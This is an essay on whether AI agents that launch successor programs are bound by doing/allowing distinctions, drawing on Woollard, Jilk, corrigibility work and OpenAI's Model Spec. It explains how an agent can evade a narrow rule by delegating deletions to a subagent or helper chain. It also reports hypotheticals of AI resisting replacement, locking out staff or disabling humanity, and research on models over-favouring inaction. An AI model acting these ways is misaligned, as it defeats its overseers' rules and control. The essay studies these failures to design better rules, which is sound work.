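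Whether Scheffler's defence of the distinction covers an AI builder depends on whether a machine can regulate its conduct according to reasons. If Talbot and his colleagues are right that it can't, Scheffler's argument gives the builder no reason of its own to distinguish doing from allowing. If List is right that machines could make moral judgements and answer for what they do, Scheffler's argument might apply. Kamm warns that defences based on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to machines without subjective experience. This worry may be less serious for Scheffler's argument, since it concerns responsibility and doesn't obviously require subjective experience.

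### An empty car

Woollard defends the distinction by appealing to both the victim and the agent. In *The New Trolley Problem*, she argues that a driverless car without passengers is subject to the constraint against doing harm but lacks the usual permission to allow it.

The permission to allow harm protects people from having to put themselves at others' service, but a car doesn't own its body as a person does. Woollard finds List's view of machine rights highly plausible. List compares these rights to those of a university, which doesn't matter for its own sake, and holds that machines should have only the rights that serve the interests of beings who do. It is unclear who would benefit from giving an empty car the right to stay out of a rescue.

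Bob may drive on as the boulder rolls towards Victor, because stopping it would kill Bob. If such a car were in Bob's place and only on its way to be washed, stopping the boulder would cost the car's owner some expensive repairs, and it seems that the car should stop it.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) describes a harder case, in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a driverless car brakes, he will hit and kill them. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him but save them. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because requiring it to intervene would be too demanding.

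Woollard asks who would find the requirement too demanding. If the car must not kill the motorcyclist, the reason is presumably his right to life, not the burden on the car, so she sets that question aside by supposing that killing him would be permissible. A human driver could still refuse to do it, but nobody in an empty car would face that demand. The programmers have to make the car respond in some way, and making it accelerate is in principle no more demanding for them than making it brake. Woollard thinks society could require cars to minimise traffic deaths as a condition of using the road, provided that people agree intervening is permissible, the law protects those involved and the engineering isn't too difficult. The first proviso is essential because, without it, a car taking two patients to hospital would have to run over one pedestrian.

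Passengers complicate the argument. Suppose the car could save the crowd by moving into the motorcycle's path, which would endanger a passenger. She isn't being asked to do anything, since the car moves with her inside it, so we can't object that this asks too much of her. Woollard suggests that she is now protected by a constraint on others rather than by a permission to allow harm. The constraint forbids them to put her at risk by using the thing that contains her.

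Stopping a harmful program can also endanger other people. Suppose a builder could stop one only by crashing a server that also runs a ward's heart monitors. The patients on those monitors have a claim against the crash, even though the builder has none.

### A duty to cancel

Most builders are more like the empty car. In Cancellation, for example, Foot's account implies that the builder merely allows the loss of the records, because a technician launched the program. A human builder could sometimes object that their time is their own, but an AI builder's time isn't its own. If cancelling burdens nobody else, there is nothing to weigh against the records of 200 patients. Failing to cancel may therefore be wrong even though it only allows the harm.

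The distinction still limits what the builder may do to help. The builder may not wipe the disk that holds the maternity records, because those patients have the same protection against a machine as against a person. But it is no longer free to stand by when it could help without harming anyone.

This also removes Woollard's reason for a builder to put its own victims first, because that reason depended on a passer-by's permission to allow harm. Without that permission, strangers can demand as much of the builder as its own victims can. Unruh's explanation still works, because she bases the special duty to victims on having put them at risk.

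If machines aren't moral agents, then strictly speaking an AI that builds a successor has no duties. Woollard notes that, in that case, a claim about what a driverless car must do is a claim about how people must design it.

### Whose costs count?

The builder may not own its time, but the hospital pays for it, so a builder that helped every organisation in trouble would be using the hospital's property to help strangers. Woollard accepts that owners may withhold their property, but she thinks this permission is much weaker than the permission to withhold their bodies and depends more on convention. She also accepts that a requirement to intervene could demand too much of programmers, owners or users if they risked being held responsible for an unjust killing.

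Antti Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020) gives a reason to discount some of these burdens, arguing that people who choose to use a self-driving vehicle are typically to some degree liable for the danger it creates. According to Woollard, Kauppinen concludes that such cars should shift risk from innocent outsiders to their users, though she thinks other distinctions may also matter. By the same reasoning, a hospital that chooses to run storage agents has little reason to complain if their builder uses computing time to stop the damage they do, though it could reasonably complain if the builder used that time to police another company's servers.

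Owners' views about what is too demanding are also not very reliable. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports surveys in which people wanted their own self-driving car to always save its passenger, but wanted other people's cars to minimise overall harm.

A general duty to intervene could also be dangerous. A builder that had to prevent harm wherever it could would have a reason to watch other people's programs, seek wider permissions and overrule staff who disagreed with it. It would sometimes intervene wrongly, because a program that erases records at patients' request can look just like one that destroys them by accident. Thousands of copies of the builder could make the same mistake in one night. The permission humans have to stand by happens to limit such meddling, and machines without that permission would need some other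 limit.

List's view of machine rights could give the distinction moral weight for an AI. If people are safer around machines that are free to leave other people's programs alone, machines should have that freedom for people's sake. But the freedom would extend only as far as it made people safer. It could excuse an AI builder for not searching other departments' servers for trouble, but not for ignoring a program that it knows is deleting the wrong files and has authority to cancel. When the builder isn't sure, it can alert a member of staff, which is rarely dangerous.

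AI systems might also have interests of their own. Woollard's argument relies on List's claim that machines don't matter for their own sake because they lack consciousness. If an AI that builds another were conscious and had a life that could go well or badly, requiring it to help whenever others would gain more than it lost would treat it as common property. Her defence of the human permission not to help would then seem to apply to it too.

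Even so, it's unclear what would count as the builder's body, since the server belongs to the hospital. Having interests also wouldn't excuse the builder from sending one command to stop the program. Woollard thinks people have to make substantial sacrifices when they are personally involved in an emergency, and sending a command would be a tiny one. The builder's interests would matter more if it could stop the program only by erasing its own memory.

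### Drafting a convention

Woollard thinks the exact form of the constraint on self-driving cars is still unsettled. How far such cars may allow harm depends partly on what burdens a society requires owners and manufacturers to accept before it lets the cars onto the road. She suggests that people may be negotiating new distinctions for machines more than discovering how the old ones apply.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) already includes rules of this kind for AI agents, in a constitution for an agent with a deontological morality, one that forbids certain acts however good their results. Under one article, causing harm is morally weightier than allowing it. Another permits agents to pursue "personal ends" even when they could do more good otherwise. Protecting victims is a good reason to apply the first article to a machine, but the second simply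 copies a human privilege. A storage agent with no personal ends has no use for the permission, and if it treats its assigned task as a personal end, it could cite the permission to justify tidying a disk while another program destroys patients' records.

In guidance reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic asks its AI model Claude to consider whether it would directly cause a harm or only help a human who did the harm. The passage on avoiding harm makes no such appeal to the agent's own life. Directness is one of several factors, along with the harm's severity and the number of people affected. Anthropic adds that being a distant cause of harm is still not good, and that Claude should never assume an unhelpful response is automatically safe.

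*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI agents owe the public reasonable care, which means taking as much care to prevent harm as a reasonable person would in similar circumstances. If Woollard is right about the empty car, that standard may be too low for a builder that can read a whole log in seconds and stop a program with one command. When we decide what to expect of a reasonable person, we already allow for the fact that people get tired and afraid and have lives of their own.

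## What a rule about an agent's own actions covers

Suppose the hospital's builder has only one rule, "do not delete patient records". Whoever wrote it was probably thinking of an agent that sends a deletion command, not one that starts another program and leaves the deleting to it. The rule could mean at least four things:

1. The narrow rule forbids only deletions that the builder carries out itself.
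2. The doing rule forbids the builder to do the harm in Foot's sense, so the builder may neither initiate nor sustain a sequence that destroys the records.
3. The successor clause keeps the narrow rule and adds that its holder may create only agents bound by the same rules, this clause included.
4. The agent-neutral rule tells the builder to keep deletions to a minimum, whoever performs them.

The table applies each version to a program that has no rule of its own and will delete records if it runs. In the last two rows, a technician launched the program.

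| What the builder does | Narrow rule | Doing rule | Successor clause | Agent-neutral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the program but never starts it | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted if nobody else will run it |
| Launches it | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden, if starting a program counts as creating an agent | Forbidden |
| Renews its computing time | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
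| Doesn't cancel it | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

The successor clause restricts creating a program but not supporting one later. It forbids the builder from creating a program that will sit unused on a disk forever, yet allows it to fund a technician's program for months. The doing rule allows creating the idle program but forbids renewing the funding for the technician's program. A hospital could sensibly adopt both rules.

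If the builder itself launched the program, it broke the rule against doing harm at the launch. Whether it breaks the rule again by staying silent later depends on whether letting oneself do harm counts as doing harm. A hospital that wants the builder to cancel its own successors should therefore state that requirement in the rule.

### Why an obedient builder might build

Under the narrow rule, a builder's best plan can be to build a destructive successor, which it can do without breaking the rule. Suppose the builder's task is worth 10 if the records are deleted and 6 if they stay, and building a successor reduces that value by 1. The builder can't delete the records itself, so working alone yields 6. A successor without the rule can delete them, which yields 10 − 1 = 9. A builder that picks the most valuable of all the plans open to it will therefore build the successor, without any wish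 to harm patients.

The doing rule and the successor clause both forbid that plan. Building a successor that keeps the records yields only 6 − 1 = 5, so the builder does the work itself, which yields 6.

The builder needn't be sure what the successor will do. If there is a probability *p* that the successor deletes the records, and otherwise it does the job without deleting them, building it is worth 5 + 4*p* on average. That beats 6 whenever *p* is more than a quarter. Under the narrow rule, then, the builder gains from launching a successor that has only a 30 per cent chance of destroying the records. (The doing rule needs some limit on acceptable risk here, which is a problem of its own.)

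Making successors harder to build would help only if the effort of building one subtracted more than the 4 points that deletion adds, and starting another copy of a program usually takes very little effort. A real agent may not choose plans by comparing totals, but training that rewarded finished tasks and punished only the agent's own deletions would push it toward the same plan.

### Closing the leak in every generation

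Suppose the hospital adds a simpler clause, "create only agents that obey the rule against deleting records". The builder creates a middleman that obeys that rule but doesn't have the new clause. The middleman deletes nothing itself, but it creates a third program that has no rules, and that program deletes the records. Creating two programs reduces the yield by 2, to 8, which is still more than 6.

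If the clause is extended to cover the middleman, an agent can still get around it by adding another program to the chain. A chain of three programs yields 7, and a chain of four yields 6, which is no better than honest work. But if each program reduced the yield by only 0.01, even a chain of 399 would yield more than honest work. Covering a fixed number of generations only makes the clause less profitable to get around, so the clause must also forbid building a program that would violate the clause itself.

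Some software licences, such as the GNU General Public License, already work like this. It lets people distribute modified versions of a program only under the same licence, which includes this requirement. A similar rule for agents can be made precise, although it sounds circular to define a permitted agent as one that creates only permitted agents. An agent fails the test if some chain of creations, however long, could lead from it to a deletion, and otherwise it passes.

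Even a clause that covers itself has gaps. A short script that works through a fixed list of 200 files makes no decisions, so the builder could argue that it isn't an agent. The builder could also take an agent that somebody else created and ask it to delete the records, or remove the rule from its instructions. The doing rule covers all of these cases because it applies however the builder starts the harmful sequence.

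The successor clause is attractive because it seems easier to check than Foot's categories, which require a judgement about causes. How easy it is depends on what "bound" means. If it means only that the successor's instructions contain the rule, anyone can check by reading them, but the hospital learns little because the successor may still disobey. If "bound" means that the successor will never delete a record, checking may be impossible.

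### Rules as sets of permitted histories

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, proves that impossibility mathematically for a very general kind of agent. In each cycle, the agent takes an action that depends on everything that has happened so far, then receives a new perception. A history is a finite record of these actions and perceptions. A rule is a subset *G* of the set *H* of all possible histories, and *G* contains the histories the rule permits. The hospital's narrow rule is the set of histories in which the agent never sends a command that deletes a patient's record.

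Jilk considers only rules that permit some histories and forbid others. He also requires that an agent that has obeyed the rule so far can always keep obeying it. The question is then whether a given agent's history will stay within *G*, the set of permitted histories, whatever the agent perceives.

Jilk shows that some agents always stay inside *G* and others don't. He then applies Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can sort every program correctly. So no procedure can determine for every agent whether it obeys the rule.

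(There is a small gap in the proof. Jilk's agent acts before it sees what happens next, so it needs one action that is permitted whatever comes. His definition guarantees only that for each thing that might come, some action would have been permitted. This doesn't matter for the hospital's rule, which an agent can always obey by doing nothing.)

An example shows why the result holds. A successor might work on a long calculation, one step per cycle, and delete the records if the calculation ever finishes. To know whether the records are safe, the builder has to know whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer that question for every calculation.

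This only slightly weakens the narrow rule as a guide to action. A builder can follow it one command at a time, because it can easily recognise a deletion command even if nobody can predict every command it will ever send. The successor clause is harder to follow. Jilk points out that a rule covering successors may permit the creation only of agents that themselves stay inside *G*: "Otherwise our original agent will indirectly cause actions that are not Good." Before starting a program, the builder therefore has to know everything the program will ever do, and no method can determine that in every case.

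Jilk's definition of an obedient agent requires a permitted action after every permitted history, but requires nothing once the agent has broken the rule. A builder that has already launched a destructive successor is outside *G*, so this kind of rule gives it no reason to press cancel. Jilk mentions that a richer rule could mark the histories in which an agent can still "make amends", and he would prefer an agent that changes course to one that doesn't. A hospital would need a richer rule of this kind, but Jilk leaves such rules aside because his topic is certainty.

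### A filter that every successor shares

Jilk suggests a way around the problem, which he calls a deontological governor, a separate piece of software between the agent and the world. The governor receives the agent's past perceptions and actions and the next action it proposes. It lets the action through if it fits the rule and otherwise substitutes one that does.

Engineers could check the governor by hand once and wouldn't have to check it again when the agent learned something or received new code. The rule could then require every successor to use the same governor. The builder wouldn't have to predict what its successor would try to do, because the governor would stop any forbidden command.

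However, the successor must then perceive and act in the same terms as the builder. It can share the governor if it sends the same storage commands, but not if it telephones hospital staff and asks them to clear a cabinet. Jilk also isn't sure a program can always tell whether an action installs the governor properly. The rule must also forbid tampering with the governor.

The hospital can avoid some of this trouble by putting the filter in the storage system instead of inside each agent. If the storage system lets only two named staff members delete patients' records, it doesn't matter who launched the program that tries to delete them. This protects the records from every agent, as the agent-neutral rule is meant to, without giving any agent the goal of reducing deletions.

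A filter blocks only the commands on its list. A program that can't delete a record may still be able to overwrite it with zeros, or encrypt it and lose the key. Jilk makes the same point about the rule "never kill a human". A list of ways of killing is never complete, and an agent that gains from a death will find a way that isn't on the list. The alternative is an abstract rule such as "do not be the cause of a human's death", but what that rule forbids depends on what "cause" means. The hospital has to choose between the narrow rule, which a machine can apply but which misses some ways of doing harm, and the doing rule, which misses fewer but takes judgement to apply.

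### Building only what one can prove safe

Jilk's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every agent, but it's still possible to prove that a particular agent is safe. For example, an agent that never does anything obeys the rule, and so does a program that can only read files. The builder could therefore follow a stricter clause, "launch only programs that come with a proof that they never delete patients' records". Finding such a proof may be hard, but checking a finished one is mechanical. However, the builder would have to reject some harmless programs because nobody has proved them harmless.

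Jilk expected this to take a lot of work. Engineers would have to prove safety again after every change to the code, and for an agent that learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might learn. Writing in 2016, he allowed that a breakthrough in proof methods could change this. Better tools can reduce the work, but the theorem still holds.

A time limit also makes a successor's actions easier to predict. No general method can determine whether a program will ever delete a record, but one can find out whether it will do so in the next million steps, given known inputs, by running a copy for that many steps. If a successor's computing time expires every hour, the builder needs to answer this question only for the next hour. Testing every possible input may take far too much work, but the question is still decidable in principle.

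A deeper difficulty arises when the successor must also rely on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if its standards for acting allow it to build another agent with the same standards.

Suppose the builder acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants a successor that does the same. It can't list the successor's future actions, so it has to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent system of proof can establish "if this statement can be proved in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. So the builder can't give this general proof for a successor that uses the builder's own methods. It could do so for a successor with weaker methods, but that successor would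 have to build a still weaker one, and so on.

Jilk calls this analysis much more sophisticated than his own and observes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proposed solutions all limit what the agent or its successors can do. If the shared governor only compares each command with a list, Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, because nobody has to trust the successor's proofs.

### Obedient agents with disobedient helpers

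The same problem arises in work on shutting AI systems down. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues ask how to design an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off. They want the agent to stop when somebody presses the button and to pass this behaviour on to any new subsystem it creates, because the agent hasn't really stopped if its subsystems carry on. They examine several ways of designing the agent's goals and find none that meets all their requirements.

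Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, later found a similar gap in proposals to limit an AI's side effects. Some of these proposals penalise an agent for changing its own ability to achieve various goals, so that it has no reason to gather power. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could build a powerful subagent and have it keep the agent as weak as before. The penalty would stay low because, like the narrow rule, it applies only to the agent itself.

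Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Nayebi gives an agent several separate objectives in strict order, with deference to humans ahead of the task, and proves limits on how likely the agent is to violate them, even when it creates further agents. Nayebi also proves a result much like Jilk's: if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever break the rules, though it is possible to check whether it will break them within a limited period.

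### OpenAI's rules for delegated work

Companies' agents already create other agents, so companies can't wait for these problems to be solved. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may hand suitable work to sub-agents on its own initiative at the highest setting, "Ultra". By default, a sub-agent runs on the same model as its parent, so it starts with whatever that model learned in training. But a rule that exists only in the parent's instructions, like a hospital's rule about its records, has to reach the sub-agent another way. OpenAI advises users to specify how to divide the work, whether to wait for all the sub-agents, and what they should report back. A hospital would also want to specify which rules the sub-agents must follow.

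The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the version of 29 October 2026 adds a note that the model should not use delegation or indirect action to get around restrictions. This is inconsistent with the narrow rule, because a builder that may not delete records can't comply by launching a program to delete them. The words "indirect action" also seem to cover asking an agent built by somebody else to do it.

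The note is less clear about carelessness. Getting around a restriction is normally deliberate, and a builder that forgets to give its successor the rule isn't getting around anything. Another part of the Spec may cover such cases. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm, one of the five values, means respecting firm boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A builder can often foresee the consequences of launching a storage program without the rule.

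The update, however, loosens the principle about controlling and communicating side effects. Mowshowitz notes that it used to be at the "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, and is now at the "user" level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. He regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. A successor's unwanted deletions are a typical side effect of delegated work, so a hospital would do well to state its own rule about them.

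OpenAI also wants its models to depend less on the exact wording of rules. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgement where instructions run out. A builder with that judgement would see that the hospital wants to keep its records, and that it makes no difference to the hospital which program deletes them. But people wanted a rule because judgement is hard to verify.

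Two rules in an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, dated 27 October 2025, matter for a builder. Tool messages had no authority of their own, so output from a program the model had called could not by itself authorize a deletion. The model was also to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflicted. That default is sensible for an agent that hasn't started anything, but when a builder's successor is about to delete the records, the harm happens if the builder does nothing.

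### Do language models prefer to do nothing?

If language models already favour inaction, a rule that covers only what they do will lead them to overlook harm they allow. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found this tendency in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 people in the United States. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the benefits of an action conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and they favoured it more strongly than people did.

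A second study found that most of the models tended to answer "no" whatever the question, so their advice could flip with the wording. Suppose a builder sees that its successor is about to delete the records. If a supervising program asks "should I cancel it?", a model with this bias leans towards letting the deletion happen, but if the program asks "should I let it continue?", the model leans towards saving the records. Foot's distinction can't justify that difference, because the builder's relation to the harm is the same either way.

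Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced the biases to that training. This suggests that developers could reduce them, and newer models may already behave differently. The dilemmas asked for a decision or advice, and a model that recommends inaction in a story may still act when it has a task to finish.

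Developers might instead train a model to draw the line in the right place. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* tested how well models learn an ethical outlook. Its deontological constitution treats causing harm as more serious than allowing it. The researchers first trained Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to be helpful without any concern for safety. After this training, more than 90 per cent of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

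They next wrote four constitutions. One was deontological, one required the model to judge actions by their results, one was about virtues such as honesty and courage, and one required the model to be subordinate to humans. For each constitution, another model revised unsafe answers until they fit it, and the researchers trained a copy of the small model on 500 of these revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

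All four copies became much safer. The one trained on virtues was the safest and the subordinate one the least safe. The deontological copy, whose constitution consisted of strict rules, was about as safe as the one that judged actions by their consequences.

When the 500 safety examples were all about harassment or all about illegal acts, the models still became safer on other topics. They also took on much of the outlook behind the examples. The researchers asked the models whether they would endorse each of 360 statements. The deontological copies agreed more often than the copies that judged by results with statements about a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences.

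This result gives some reason to hope that a model will apply a principle to cases nobody wrote down, such as building a successor. But the experiment measured only whether models gave unsafe answers and which statements they endorsed. A model could do well on both measures and refuse to delete a file itself, yet launch a program that deletes it. A direct test would give a model the narrow rule, a task it could do better if the records were gone, and an easy way to start a helper.

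### One deletion to prevent five

The agent-neutral rule covers every case the narrow rule misses, since it counts deletions by anyone. It also requires acts that the other versions forbid. Suppose another department's program is about to delete the records of five patients, and the builder can stop it only by wiping a disk that holds the sole copy of a sixth patient's records. One deletion is fewer than five, so the agent-neutral rule requires the builder to wipe the disk. The doing rule forbids this, just as Foot says the rescue party may not drive over the man on the road.

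In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro discusses this conflict, which philosophers call the paradox of deontology. If deleting records is so bad, it seems odd to forbid one deletion that would prevent five others. The most popular answer is that such rules are agent-relative, meaning that each agent must follow them itself but needn't minimise violations in the world at large.

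That answer depends on what counts as an agent's own conduct, and D'Alessandro argues that some of the options are dangerous. Philosophers often take a rule against killing to mean that each agent should *ensure* that it doesn't kill, now or later. Suppose the builder expects that staff will make it delete 200 records next week. If it aims to minimise its own deletions over time, it should delete 50 records today to prevent the 200, if that would work. A rule focused on its present actions would forbid this. If it must minimise future deletions without deleting anything now, it has to leave the 50 alone, but it may still have a reason to lock the staff out of the system.

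D'Alessandro's main example is far more extreme. Many deontologists think the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons to benefit them. Creating a person causes both pain and pleasure, so on this view it seems wrong unless the pleasure is dramatically greater. Most humans would take this conclusion as evidence against the theory, but D'Alessandro worries that an AI might act on it.

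An AI that held this view might refuse to help anyone create new people. But if it expected humans to use it to create vast numbers of people, and wanted above all to minimise its own wrongs, it might decide to disable humanity first. D'Alessandro compares about 10¹⁰ people alive today with 10²³ or more who might exist in the future, a difference that would make the choice look easy to such an AI. Even an AI that refused to commit any wrong to prevent later ones might try to persuade humanity to stop having children.

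Other forms of deontology have different weaknesses. Some deontologists deny that many deaths are worse than one, and some of them would choose between saving a few people and saving many by flipping a coin weighted by the numbers. D'Alessandro calculates that if the choice were between human extinction and the loss of half the population, that coin would give only two-to-one odds against extinction.

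These scenarios require an AI that follows a complete moral theory wherever it leads. A rule about patients' records is much narrower, and language models, which learn from human writing, may have the common sense that stops people from acting on such arguments. D'Alessandro thinks Unruh has the right reply to the paralysis argument, so he doesn't regard every argument of this kind as sound. He claims that a system can follow respectable rules and still be unsafe, and that safety should come first when the risks are catastrophic, but he doesn't think that giving AI systems moral rules is pointless.

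D'Alessandro's discussion of replacement bears most directly on the successor clause. He considers an AI system that expects its developers to replace it, if it refuses certain orders, with a very similar version that obeys them. The old system might regard the new one in several ways. It might see the new version as a future self whose values somebody has changed, as you might think of the person who would wake up after surgery that made you a murderer. It might instead see the new version as something like a child, for whose conduct it shares responsibility, or as an independent agent. On either of the first two views, the old system seems to have a reason to prevent its replacement.

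Suppose the hospital wants to replace the builder with a version that may delete records when patients ask. If the builder's rule is "ensure that no successor of yours ever deletes a patient's record", the builder has a reason to resist the upgrade. A rule meant to make the builder careful about what it creates would then make the builder harder to correct, which Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid.

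The wording can prevent much of this. The clause should limit what the builder may create without giving it the goal of controlling what later agents do. It should not cover agents that the hospital's own staff create to replace the builder. The hospital also needs to be able to change the clause, because a clause passed unchanged from each generation to the next would preserve the hospital's mistakes along with its good ideas.
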